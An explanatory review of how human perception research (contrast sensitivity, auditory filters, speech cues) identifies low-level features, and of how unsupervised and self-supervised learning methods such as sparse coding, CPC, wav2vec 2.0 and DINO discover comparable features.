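# Do low-level features learned from speech and images resemble those that matter in human perception?

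## Which low-level features matter in human seeing and hearing, and how is that known?

Before anyone recognises a face or a word, the eye, the ear and the first stages of the brain have already extracted simple properties of the input, such as an edge at a certain slant, a patch redder than its surroundings, or energy in a narrow band of sound frequencies. Scientists who study the senses call these low-level features. Many show up in the responses of single neurons, but fewer have a proven role in what people see and hear. Finding out which ones do is a large part of psychophysics, the measurement of how perception changes with controlled changes in a stimulus.

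Since the 1990s, computer systems have learned low-level features from data. A neural network trained on unlabelled photographs or recordings tends to develop edge detectors, frequency filters and units whose activity follows the sounds of speech, without being designed to. Many of these look like the features that physiologists find in animals. If the resemblance is real, the statistics of natural images and sounds probably do much to shape early perception, and such networks could replace human viewers and listeners in some experiments. Judging the resemblance first requires knowing which features matter in human perception.

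### Filters and receptive fields

A filter is a pattern of weights. To apply one to an image, a program lays the pattern over a small patch, multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the weight at the same position, and adds up the products:

response = Σ w(x, y) · I(x, y)

An 8 by 8 pixel filter with weights of −1 in its four left-hand columns and +1 in its four right-hand columns detects vertical edges. It gives zero for a uniform patch, however bright, and a large positive number for a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. It also gives zero for a horizontal edge, because each half of the filter covers the same amount of light.

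In a sound filter, the weights run along time instead of space. For example, a filter can be ten milliseconds of a 1,000 Hz tone. When a program slides this filter along a recording, the output is large wherever the recording has energy near 1,000 Hz and close to zero during a 100 Hz rumble.

The matching notion for a neuron is its receptive field, the pattern of input that drives it. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2021) starts from the traditional definition, a region of the visual field in which stimuli make the neuron respond, and adds how the neuron responds across that region. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made the best-known measurements, in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Some neurons there, which they called simple cells, have receptive fields made of parallel strips. Light raises the cell's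 firing in "on" strips and lowers it in "off" strips. The cell sums the light within each strip, and an experimenter can use the map of strips to predict its response to a new spot of light.

Researchers usually describe such a field with a Gabor function, a sinusoidal grating that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The angle θ turns the stripes, the wavelength λ sets their width, σ sets how far the pattern extends, γ stretches or squashes it along the stripes, and the phase φ slides the stripes under the envelope. With φ = 0 a bright bar sits between two dark flanks. With φ = 90 degrees the centre falls on a border between light and dark, which makes an edge detector.

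The Gabor function is only a convenient description. Part of its appeal is a theorem that no function can locate a pattern more precisely in space and frequency together. Lindeberg objects that the theorem holds for a complex-valued pair of functions, not for the single real-valued patterns that people fit to cells, and that derivatives of a bell curve may fit the physiological and psychophysical data better. A Gabor filter with a bright central bar can also respond to plain uniform light, because its weights need not sum to zero. A report that filters "are Gabors" therefore means that a flexible family of curves fits them, and other families might fit as well.

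### Seeing: gratings, channels and colour

Vision scientists often test observers with gratings, which are patterns of light and dark stripes, because any image is a sum of sinusoidal gratings of different widths, slants and strengths. Spatial frequency is the fineness of the stripes, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle; one degree is about the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. Contrast is the strength of the stripes, calculated as the difference in luminance between the brightest and darkest points divided by twice the mean luminance. Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the lowest contrast at which an observer can see the stripes, so an observer with a sensitivity of 200 can just see a grating of 0.5% contrast. Sensitivity varies with spatial frequency, and the curve that relates them is called the contrast sensitivity function.

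Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, report that human contrast sensitivity peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on the light level and other details of the pattern. Sensitivity falls for finer and coarser patterns. They attribute the fall for fine patterns to the optics of the eye and, for coloured patterns, to the spacing of the cones, the light receptors of daylight vision. They associate the fall for coarse patterns with lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring neurons suppress each other. This reduces the influence of gradual changes in illumination, which carry little information about the objects in a scene.

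A humped curve could come from one filter covering the whole range or from many narrow ones side by side. Campbell and Robson (1968) devised a test to distinguish these possibilities in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*. They displayed gratings on a cathode-ray tube, switching the pattern on and off every second or so without changing the mean brightness, and adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely visible. They were the only observers. They compared smooth sine-wave gratings with square-wave gratings, whose stripes have sharp borders.

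A square wave is the sum of a sine wave at its own frequency (the fundamental), one at three times that frequency and a third of the strength, one at five times the frequency and a fifth of the strength, and so on. The fundamental is 4/π, or 1.273, times as strong as a sine wave of the same contrast as the square wave. If observers detect a faint square-wave grating through its fundamental alone, a sine-wave grating of the same frequency should need 1.273 times as much contrast to be seen. The measured ratio for one observer was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025. The ratio differed from the prediction only below about 0.8 cycles per degree, where the higher components lie in the range to which the eye is most sensitive.

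In a second measurement, the experimenter alternated a sine-wave and a square-wave grating with equally strong fundamentals, and the observer raised the contrast of both together until they looked different. They began to look different when the square wave's component at three times the fundamental frequency reached the contrast at which it would be visible alone. At 8 cycles per degree, this required a contrast about 40 times the detection threshold. Below that contrast, observers could not tell the square wave, with its sharp borders, from the sine wave.

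A model with a single broad filter followed by a detector of its peak output wrongly predicts that the higher components should begin to help at higher spatial frequencies than they did. The error is clearest for gratings of thin bars, whose higher components are nearly as strong as the fundamental. Campbell and Robson proposed instead a set of separate channels, each with its own detector and most sensitive to its own spatial frequency. The contrast sensitivity function is then the outline of all the channels' sensitivity curves together. Physiological evidence supported this proposal, since single cells in the cat's retina have sensitivity curves that are narrower than the human one and peak at different frequencies. Their data did not determine how narrow the channels are. The experiments also provided no evidence about orientation, which comes instead from studies of adaptation.

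Colour opponency is another low-level feature. The three types of cone respond best to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths, and later neurons carry differences between their responses: L against M, roughly red against green, and L plus M against S, roughly yellow against blue. Lindeberg uses an idealised version computed from a picture's red, green and blue values. Its red–green signal is half the red value minus half the green value, and its yellow–blue signal is half the red value plus half the green value minus the blue value. Some cells also compare colours across space, and fire most for a red centre on a green surround, for example. Colour opponency has a measurable effect on perception. Sensitivity to purely coloured gratings peaks at lower spatial frequencies than sensitivity to light and dark ones, so fine coloured stripes blend together while equally fine black-and-white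 stripes stay sharp.

### Hearing: cochlear filters and critical bands

Hearing has its own set of channels, and here the anatomy is plainer. The basilar membrane, a strip inside the coiled cochlea of the inner ear, vibrates when sound arrives, and each place along it responds to a limited range of frequencies. That range is the place's cochlear filter. (Psychoacousticians, who estimate the same filters from listening tests, usually write "auditory filter".)

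Harvey Fletcher, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed in the 1930s that such filters govern what people can hear. The classic demonstration uses masking, in which one sound makes another harder to detect. A listener tries to hear a tone in a band of noise centred on it. The experimenter widens the band without changing the noise level at each frequency, so the total noise grows. At first the tone has to become louder to stay audible. Beyond a certain width, called the critical band, the added noise makes no difference because it falls outside the filter through which the listener hears the tone.

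Fletcher published this band-widening result in 1940 in a tutorial paper that gave no methods. Allen (1996) explains in *Harvey Fletcher's role in the creation of communication acoustics* that the result was included to support earlier measurements with broad noise. Hartmann (1993) reported clear numbers from a later repetition in *Auditory demonstrations on compact disk for large N*. In a university lecture hall, 99 listeners heard a 2,000 Hz tone in ten pulses, each 5 dB weaker than the one before, and wrote down how many pulses they could hear.

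| Width of the noise band | Pulses heard (mean) | Threshold, relative to the first pulse |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10 | −45 dB |
| 10 Hz | 8.4 | −37 dB |
| 250 Hz | 5.5 | −22 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 5.6 | −23 dB |
| 10,000 Hz | 5.8 | −24 dB |

As the noise band widens from 10 to 250 Hz, the noise power rises 25-fold, or 14 dB, and the threshold for hearing the tone rose by 15 dB. Widening the band from 250 to 10,000 Hz raises the power another 40-fold, but the threshold did not rise at all. This fits a critical band of about 280 Hz at the tone's frequency, the value that Hartmann takes from earlier work. He cautions that a tone with a clear pitch stands out in wide noise, while noise in the 10 Hz band has almost as much pitch as the tone, and listeners there seem to go by overall loudness or steadiness. One formula covers both cases, but people may be listening differently in each.

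The formula, as *Mechanisms of auditory masking in marine mammals* has it, is

S = K · N · Δf

where S is the power of the tone at threshold, N the noise power per hertz, Δf the width of the critical band and K a constant. Fletcher often set K to 1 for rough calculations, which turns a single threshold in broad noise into an estimate of the bandwidth. It is a poor estimate. Standard tables put the threshold of a 2,000 Hz tone 20 dB above the noise power per hertz, which gives a band of 100 Hz where direct measurement gives 280. The two agree if K is about 0.36, so that a tone becomes audible at roughly a third of the noise power in its band.

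Patterson (1995), in *The auditory filterbank*, judged the band-widening method insensitive and subject to a confound that made filters seem narrower than they are, but concluded that Fletcher's assumptions about the shape and spacing of the filters were essentially right. The better method, which Patterson had introduced earlier, puts the tone in a gap in the noise and widens the gap. As Moore explains in the handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics*, less noise gets through the filter as the gap grows, so the tone's threshold drops, and the rate of the drop at each gap width gives the height of the filter at that distance from its centre. Noise on both sides also prevents listeners from attending to a neighbouring filter that lets in nearly all of the tone and much less of the noise, as they do when the noise is on one side only.

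The filters that emerge have a rounded top and steep sides. Their width, expressed as that of a rectangular filter passing the same total noise power, depends on the centre frequency F in hertz:

ERB = 24.7 · (0.00437F + 1)

The equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB) is about 35 Hz at a centre frequency of 100 Hz, 132 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 460 Hz at 4,000 Hz. About thirty filters, each one ERB wide and laid edge to edge, cover 100 to 8,000 Hz.

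Judgements of pitch lead to a similar scale. In the 1930s psychologists asked listeners to adjust tones until they seemed equally far apart in pitch, and built the mel scale from the results. A common formula for it is mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + F/700). The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, and the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz only 24. Speech engineers have long spaced their hand-designed filters along this scale. The mel scale describes judged pitch and the ERB formula describes masking, so the two need not match, but both are finer at low frequencies than at high ones.

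For the shape of a cochlear filter over time, the standard approximation is the gammatone, which describes its response to a click:

g(t) = tⁿ⁻¹ · exp(−2πbt) · cos(2πf₀t + φ)

The impulse response of a gammatone filter is a tone at the centre frequency f₀ that grows quickly and fades more slowly. The bandwidth b sets how fast it grows and fades, and the order n, usually 4, sets the shape of the rise. With b equal to the ERB, the amplitude peaks after about 3.6 milliseconds in a 1,000 Hz filter and about 13 milliseconds in a 100 Hz filter, because narrower filters respond more slowly.

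The gammatone was derived from recordings in animals. Physiologists played noise into the ear, recorded when a single fibre of the auditory nerve fired, and correlated the firing with the sound waveform that preceded it. This procedure, called reverse correlation, estimates the fibre's response to a click, and the gammatone was a convenient equation for the result. *An Efficient Auditory Filterbank Based on the Gammatone Function* (Patterson, Nimmo-Smith and colleagues, 1987) then compared it with the filter shape that predicts human masking. The two agreed extremely well over the first 40 dB below the peak and stayed within about 2 dB of each other down to 60 dB. This close agreement between nerve recordings in small mammals and detection thresholds in people is far stronger evidence than either alone. However, the gammatone is almost symmetric in frequency, whereas the human filter becomes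 lopsided in loud sound. Animals are also imperfect substitutes for people, since the cat's filter is about 22% wider than the human one, according to *Tonotopic Selectivity in Cats and Humans*.

Further up the auditory pathway, neurons respond to patterns that extend over time as well as frequency. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (Brito and Gerstner, 2016) treats these patterns as the auditory counterpart of the oriented fields in V1. Physiologists draw them as a spectro-temporal receptive field, a map of which frequencies raise or lower a neuron's firing and after what delay. For one neuron in the auditory forebrain of a zebra finch, sound between about 2.5 and 7 kHz raises the firing 12 milliseconds later and lowers it 18 milliseconds later. Such a neuron responds to the onset of a sound in that range but only weakly to a steady one. Others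 respond to a frequency that glides up or down.

### The cues of speech

A cue is an acoustic property that listeners use to tell speech sounds apart. Most cues are patterns of energy across cochlear filters and over tens of milliseconds.

Voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal folds starting to vibrate, separates "bat" from "pat". In English it is usually under 20 milliseconds for *b* and over 50 for *p*. If an experimenter lengthens it in small equal steps, listeners report *b* up to a delay of about 25 milliseconds and *p* beyond it, rather than hearing a gradual change.

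Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth, which appear as peaks in the spectrum. The lowest two largely identify a vowel. In a typical man's voice they lie near 270 and 2,300 Hz in "heed" and near 730 and 1,100 Hz in "hod". Formant movements identify consonants. In the first few dozen milliseconds after the mouth opens, the formants move to their vowel positions along different paths for "ba", "da" and "ga". The third formant starts low in "rock" and high in "lock".

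Hissing consonants differ in the spectrum of their noise. The energy of *s* is mostly above 4 kHz, while that of *sh* starts about an octave lower. Pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, marks questions and emphasis and distinguishes words in languages such as Mandarin. It also helps slightly to distinguish *b* from *p*, because the voice starts at a slightly lower pitch after *b*.

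The ear can extract both pitch and formants from one signal because cochlear filters are narrower at low frequencies than at high ones. A voice at 100 Hz has components at multiples of 100 Hz. By the ERB formula, the filters are narrower than 100 Hz up to a centre frequency of about 700 Hz, so the lowest components fall into separate filters and give a precise pitch. Above that, several components share each filter, so only the broad outline of the spectrum remains, which includes the higher formants.

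### From a neuron's response to what people perceive

A feature can be present in the nervous system without affecting perception. The low-frequency filters of the cochlea respond later than the high-frequency ones, and this lag appears in the firing of the auditory nerve. Yet when Patterson tested listeners, the lag did not change the timbre (tone quality) of sounds, and Patterson and colleagues took this as grounds to remove it from their model when convenient. Showing whether a feature affects perception therefore requires testing people's responses as well as recording from nerves.

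Masking experiments are one way to identify the features that matter in perception. If noise at one frequency hides a tone at another, the listener depends on a channel that responds to both. The same reasoning applies in vision when one grating hides another.

Adaptation works by fatigue. An observer stares at a strong grating for a minute or so, and the experimenter then measures the threshold for seeing faint test gratings. The threshold rises for test gratings of similar spatial frequency and slant but hardly changes for very different ones. Legge (1976), in *Adaptation to a spatial impulse*, measured the relative rise in threshold and accounted for the results with a model built from receptive fields. The selectivity for slant links perception to oriented cells such as those in V1, since retinal cells mostly have round receptive fields. Adaptation alone cannot show which cells are responsible.

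Reverse correlation also works with a whole person in place of a nerve fibre. On each of several thousand trials, the observer looks for a faint pattern in fresh random noise and answers yes or no. The experimenter then subtracts the average noise on "no" trials from the average noise on "yes" trials. The difference shows where extra light made a "yes" more likely, which is in effect the filter the observer was applying. This filter may differ from the ideal one for the task and from the receptive field of any single neuron. The method needs many trials, and it assumes that the observer's responses are close to a weighted sum of the input.

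Speech researchers often measure how much a change in one cue offsets a change in another. For example, a recording with a voice onset time of 25 milliseconds can fall on the border between *b* and *p*. Listeners then lean towards *p* if the voice starts at a high pitch and towards *b* if it starts low. By varying both properties in steps, an experimenter can find how many milliseconds of voice onset time make up for a given change in pitch. This measures how much each cue counts relative to the other for that listener in that condition. A cue that doesn't shift the border has no demonstrated role in the contrast, even if neurons respond to it clearly.

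### Shape, information and use

To say that a feature in a trained network "resembles" a human one can mean three different things.

Resemblance can mean that the shapes match. For example, a learned filter may look like the receptive field of a simple cell, or its response to a click may look like a gammatone. Filters in a network's first layer can be compared directly, because their weights apply to pixels or sound samples. In deeper layers, an experimenter has to estimate the effective filter from the responses, as physiologists do.

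Resemblance can mean that the network contains the same information as human perception. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. For example, a researcher freezes the network, feeds it thousands of syllables, records the activity in one layer, and trains the probe to tell from that activity whether each syllable began with *b* or *p*. If the probe succeeds on new syllables, a simple calculation can recover the distinction from that layer. The raw recording contains the distinction too, so the result needs to be compared with that of a probe trained on the sound itself or on a hand-designed summary of it. Training a probe can also distort the comparison with people by adding a bias of its own. Cai and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies that trained a contrast classifier on top of a network to look for a human-like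 contrast sensitivity function. They instead measured how far the network's activity changes from one image to another, with no extra training.

Resemblance can also mean that the network uses the information as people do, so that when a feature changes, the network's output changes in the same direction and by as much as a person's response would. Neither similar filter shapes nor a successful probe establishes this. A speech recogniser could have gammatone-like filters in its first layer, and a probe could recover voice onset time from its activity to the millisecond, yet it could still distinguish *b* from *p* mainly by the strength of the burst as the lips open. Speech researchers test which cues listeners use by editing the voice onset time, the pitch and the burst separately and seeing where the answer changes between *b* and *p*. The same test can be applied to a network.

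## How can a system discover features without labels?

Most image and speech recognisers learn from examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph marked "dog" or a recording with its transcript. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error between its output and the label. Unsupervised learning has no labels, so it needs another quantity to reduce, which a program can calculate from the images or sounds alone. The quantity that training reduces is called the objective. It determines which properties of the input it helps to keep and which the network can lose without increasing the objective, so it affects any later comparison with human perception.

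### Efficient coding

The idea behind the earliest objectives came from the study of the senses. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) hypothesized that sensory relays, the stations where nerve cells pass signals on to other nerve cells, recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He compared a relay to an editor who rejects whatever has appeared before. Later writers named the idea efficient coding.

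Barlow took the definition of redundancy from information theory:

redundancy = 1 − H / (C · T)

Here H is the average information in a message, T is its average duration and C is the capacity of the channel, the greatest rate at which it can carry information. Suppose two nerve fibres can each fire or stay silent in a given instant. Together they could carry two bits. If they always do the same thing, and fire half of the time, they carry only one bit, so the redundancy is 50%. Moving the message onto a single fibre removes the redundancy without losing information, because the state of one fibre determines the state of the other.

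Natural images are highly redundant. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* gives the example of neighbouring pixels, where the brightness of one is a good guide to the brightness of the other. A code that transmits every pixel separately therefore transmits redundant information. Edge filters ignore uniform regions, so they are a plausible component of an efficient code.

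However, *Bayesian efficient coding* describes Atick and Redlich's finding that removing every correlation is optimal only when the signal is much stronger than the noise. When the signal is weak, some overlap between neurons helps because later stages can average out the noise. *Natural Image Coding in V1* also points out that a code can transmit as much information as possible without transmitting the information that matters to the animal.

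Barlow later gave up part of the hypothesis. The two optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibres, while V1 alone has about a billion neurons. The extra neurons cannot add information about what the eyes see, so Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, concluded that redundancy probably rises in the cortex. A compressed code would also be bad for learning. An animal learning which sights predict food must keep count of how often each sight occurs, which is hard if every neuron helps represent hundreds of sights. Ten neurons that are each on or off can distinguish about 1,000 sights, but in a simple model of counting, reliably estimating how often each of those sights occurs takes about 1,000 neurons. Barlow came to think that a good code makes the hidden regularities of the input explicit, whether or not it is compressed.

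### Sparse coding

In a sparse code, only a few of many units are active for any one input. The psychologist David Field argued for such codes in 1994. As *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) summarises his argument, removing correlations between pairs of pixels does not remove the more complicated dependencies that oriented edges create, but a code can exploit these if each unit is inactive for most inputs and fires strongly for its preferred structure. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, turned this into a learning procedure.

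The procedure describes an image patch I(x, y) as a weighted sum of filters φᵢ(x, y), with an activity aᵢ for each filter, and looks for the filters and activities that minimise

E = Σ [ I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) ]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, summed over filters and weighted by λ. Olshausen and Field tried three penalty functions S, including the absolute value |a|, and all gave similar results.

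A patch of two pixels is enough to show how the penalty works. Let the input be (1, 1), let the penalty be 0.1 times the sum of absolute activities, and let the available filters be (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, all of length 1. The lowest cost for each choice of filters is:

| Filters in use | Activities | Squared error | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 1.364 | 0.0025 | 0.1364 | 0.139 |
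| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.0050 | 0.1900 | 0.195 |
| (1, 0) only | 0.95 | 1.0025 | 0.0950 | 1.098 |
| None | – | 2.0000 | 0 | 2.000 |

The diagonal filter gives a lower loss because it describes both pixels with one moderately large activity instead of two smaller ones. For the input (1, 0), however, the filter (1, 0) alone gives a lower loss (0.098) than the diagonal filter alone (0.568). A sparse code therefore favours filters that match whole patterns recurring in the data.

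Learning alternates between two steps. In the inference step, the program keeps the filters fixed and finds the best activities for one patch. Each activity rises in proportion to how well its filter matches the patch and falls in proportion to how much of that match other active filters account for, while the penalty pushes it towards zero. In the example, the filter (1, 0) matches the input with a strength of 1. The diagonal filter, at an activity of 1.364, accounts for 0.965 of this. The remaining 0.035 is below the 0.05 needed to overcome the penalty, so the activity of (1, 0) stays at zero.

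In the update step the program changes the filters slightly to reduce the remaining error:

Δφᵢ = η · average of aᵢ · (I − reconstruction)

where η is a small learning rate. Suppose that the filter (1, 0) were the only one available and the input were (1, 0.2). The best activity is 0.95, which leaves an error of (0.05, 0.2). With η = 0.1, the filter moves to about (1.005, 0.019), a little closer to the direction of the input. Only active filters change, so each one drifts towards the patterns for which it is already in use. The program also rescales the filters as it goes, because otherwise they could escape the penalty by growing longer while their activities shrank.

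The best-known run, in Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started with 192 random filters and updated them after every 100 image patches, for about 400,000 patches in total. The patches were 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most of the filters became edge detectors that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. To check that the procedure was not simply biased towards edges, Olshausen and Field also ran it on artificial images built from known parts. It recovered isolated pixels from images made of isolated pixels, and gratings from images made of gratings, so the edges in the main result came from the photographs. They did have to filter the photographs first to reduce the dominance of coarse patterns, and such choices also influence what a system learns.

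### Principal components and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to find structure in unlabelled data. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the first component is (1, 1)/√2, which is proportional to the pair's average brightness and has a variance of 1.9. The second is (1, −1)/√2, which is proportional to their difference and has a variance of 0.1. The first component alone preserves 95% of the variance, and the two outputs are uncorrelated.

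PCA doesn't find edge detectors when applied to patches of natural images. Its components spread over the whole patch, and most don't look like any known receptive field. This is because PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. An edge, like the borders in Campbell and Robson's square-wave gratings, is sharp only because its component sine waves line up at one point. If a program shifts the waves relative to one another, the edge disappears but every pairwise correlation stays the same. Olshausen and Field found that images whose waves had been scrambled this way gave components that looked the same as those from natural images.

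A second demonstration used a picture of squiggly lines. A program that generated new pictures matching its statistics for pairs of pixels, up to eight pixels apart, produced no lines. A program that matched the statistics of whole three-by-three blocks of pixels reproduced the local line structure.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this further structure. It treats the data as a mixture of sources that vary independently of one another and looks for filters that separate them. Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation. Suppose a pair of signals takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The signals are uncorrelated but dependent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. Many ICA algorithms search for directions in which the data's distribution is least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent signals is closer to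 a bell curve than the signals are.

Savin, Joshi and Triesch (2010) illustrate the difference from PCA in *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, using two independent signals that are usually near zero and occasionally large. They rotated the pair so that each input mixed both signals. All directions then had equal variance, so PCA could not single one out, and the weights of a simulated neuron with a PCA-like learning rule would drift at random. When they added a mechanism that adjusts the neuron's excitability to keep its firing sparse, its weights settled on one of the original signals. With natural images as input, the same neuron developed an oriented filter. The model belongs to a larger family of rules called nonlinear Hebbian learning, which strengthen a connection when the cells on both sides are active together.

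ICA and sparse coding have much in common because independent sources in natural images tend to be sparse. Standard ICA, however, has no more filters than inputs, reconstructs the input exactly and computes each output directly from the input. Sparse coding allows some reconstruction error and can use more filters than inputs, as in the two-pixel example with three filters. Its outputs also depend on one another, since the filters jointly reconstruct each patch.

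Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, still chose PCA, partly because earlier work had shown that principal components of patches that fade out towards their borders can combine into Gabor-like filters. They built a network of 11 layers, each of which applies fixed oriented filters and then compresses the outputs with PCA, and trained it on only 10,000 images. To test the final layer, they showed people either a group of images that strongly activated one unit or the group that activated it least, and asked which of two other groups matched. People chose correctly on 87% of trials, against 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained on a million labelled images. Because the edge detectors were built in, the experiment shows that PCA can build recognisable features on top of edges, but not that it would discover the edges.

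### Predicting the future: CPC

Since the late 2010s, most work has moved to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting part of its input from the rest. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) argue that a model uses most of its capacity on fine detail if it has to reproduce everything, such as the next samples of a sound wave or the missing pixels of an image. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) instead trains the network only to pick out the true continuation from a set of candidates.

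For speech, the method works as follows. An encoder turns the raw waveform into a list of numbers, z, for every 10 milliseconds. A second network condenses everything up to the present moment t into a context, c. For each of the next 12 steps, up to 120 milliseconds ahead, the system scores how well a candidate fits the context:

f(candidate) = exp(zᵀ W c)

where W is a learned matrix, with a separate one for each step ahead. One candidate is the true continuation and the others are stretches of sound from elsewhere. The training loss, InfoNCE, is

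L = −log [ f(true) / sum of f over all candidates ]

If eight candidates all have the same score, the loss is log 8, or about 2.08. If the true candidate scores ten times as high as each of the others, the loss falls to −log(10/17), or about 0.53. Subtracting the loss L from the logarithm of the number of candidates N gives a lower bound, log N − L, on the information that the context and the future share, so reducing the loss raises the bound.

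The loss rewards the network for keeping whatever distant parts of a signal have in common, such as the speech sound in progress or the speaker's voice. Local noise is no help in choosing the right continuation, so the network can drop it. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this with a probe that identified phones (individual speech sounds) in 41 classes:

| Input to the probe | Phones identified correctly |
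|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% |
| MFCCs | 39.7% |
| CPC, predicting 2 steps ahead | 28.5% |
| CPC, predicting 12 steps ahead | 64.6% |
| Network trained with phone labels | 74.6% |

MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) are a hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum that uses the mel scale. The network learned almost nothing about phones when it was trained to predict only 20 milliseconds ahead, presumably because sound changes so smoothly over short times that the task is easy without recognizing phones.

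Accuracy also depends on where the wrong candidates come from. It was 65.2% when they all came from the same recording, but 57.3% when they all came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers. This is probably because the voice alone rules out most candidates from other speakers, so tracking the speech sounds helps less. A separate probe on the 12-step network identified the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy, so CPC's features carry information about the speaker as well as the phones.

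In the version for images, the network predicts lower rows of patches from the rows above. Van den Oord and colleagues first converted the images to greyscale, which makes the task harder to solve by matching colours but also prevents the network from learning colour opponency.

### Filling in what is missing: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and masked autoencoders

Masked prediction hides parts of the input and uses the context on both sides to recover them. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used version for speech. An encoder reads the raw waveform and produces one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio. The training program picks 6.5% of these time steps at random and masks ten consecutive steps starting at each one. These spans can overlap, so about 49% of the steps are hidden, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, long enough to cover several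 phones.

A quantiser converts the encoder's output at each masked step into one of up to 102,400 learned sound units. A second network receives the masked sequence and must pick out the true unit for each masked step from among 100 others, drawn from other masked steps in the same utterance. The loss has the same form as InfoNCE, with an extra term that favours using all the units equally often, since the task would be meaningless if every sound received the same unit.

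The candidates all come from the same utterance, so the speaker and microphone are the same and help little in choosing between them. The objective mainly rewards information about what changes within an utterance and can be inferred from its surroundings, and much of this information is phonetic. After training on 53,200 hours of unlabelled audio, the system needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clean recordings.

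HuBERT has almost the same architecture but takes its targets from clustering. *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?* (Millet and Dunbar, 2022) describes the training procedure. An algorithm first sorts short frames of speech into clusters by their MFCCs, and the network learns to predict each frame's cluster, including those of frames hidden from it. The algorithm then sorts the frames again by activity in the network's sixth layer, and training restarts from scratch with the new labels. The objective rewards information that separates clusters, but not information about differences within a cluster.

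MFCCs also slightly reflect human hearing, because the mel scale is based on listeners' judgements of pitch. If HuBERT learned a human-like spacing of frequencies, that would therefore be weaker evidence about the statistics of speech than the same spacing in CPC or wav2vec 2.0, whose targets come from the raw waveform.

Probing each layer shows how much detail these networks discard. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) found that pitch is easiest to recover from early layers and that speaker identity fades with depth, while HuBERT's phone information peaks in layers 7 and 8 of 12. In wav2vec 2.0, the last two layers become more sensitive again to noise and pitch shifts. A network can therefore appear to keep a cue in one layer and lose it in another.

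Masked autoencoders, which researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced in 2021, apply masking to images and predict the missing pixels directly instead of choosing among candidates. The program cuts a picture into square patches and hides about three quarters of them. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder fills in the pixels of the rest. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels of the hidden patches.

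Predicting hidden pixels rewards the network for keeping colour, brightness, texture and layout, since all of them help with the prediction. It gives no reward for detail that the visible patches leave undetermined. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), predicting grey (0.5) gives the lowest average squared error, 0.25, compared with 0.5 for predicting black or white. Masked autoencoders therefore tend to produce blurry reconstructions.

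### Matching two views: DINO and DINOv2

Self-distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In DINO, published in 2021, the program takes several crops of one photograph and distorts their colours, contrast and sharpness at random. The teacher sees only large crops, while the student sees large and small ones. Each turns its crop into a set of probabilities over many arbitrary categories, and the student's weights change to reduce

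L = −Σ p(teacher) · log p(student)

where the sum runs over the categories. The teacher gets no training of its own. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so it changes more smoothly than the student.

This loss doesn't prevent both networks from giving the same output for every picture, in which case they would agree perfectly and learn nothing. A contrastive loss penalises this because the true candidate can't be identified when all the outputs are identical. DINO avoids it by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no single category dominates, and by sharpening them, so that they don't spread evenly over all the categories.

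The objective favours features that survive cropping and distortion, such as the kind of object in view and its overall shape, and pushes the network to ignore exact colour, contrast and sharpness. This matters for comparisons with human vision because people easily recognise a faded photograph and also see that it has faded. DINOv2, released in 2023 and trained on 142 million selected images, adds a masked task in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches given only to the teacher. This gives more weight to local detail. In speech, data2vec uses a similar arrangement in which the student predicts the averaged activity of the teacher's top layers, as Sadok and Alameda-Pineda explain.

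### Learning without reward in the mouse brain

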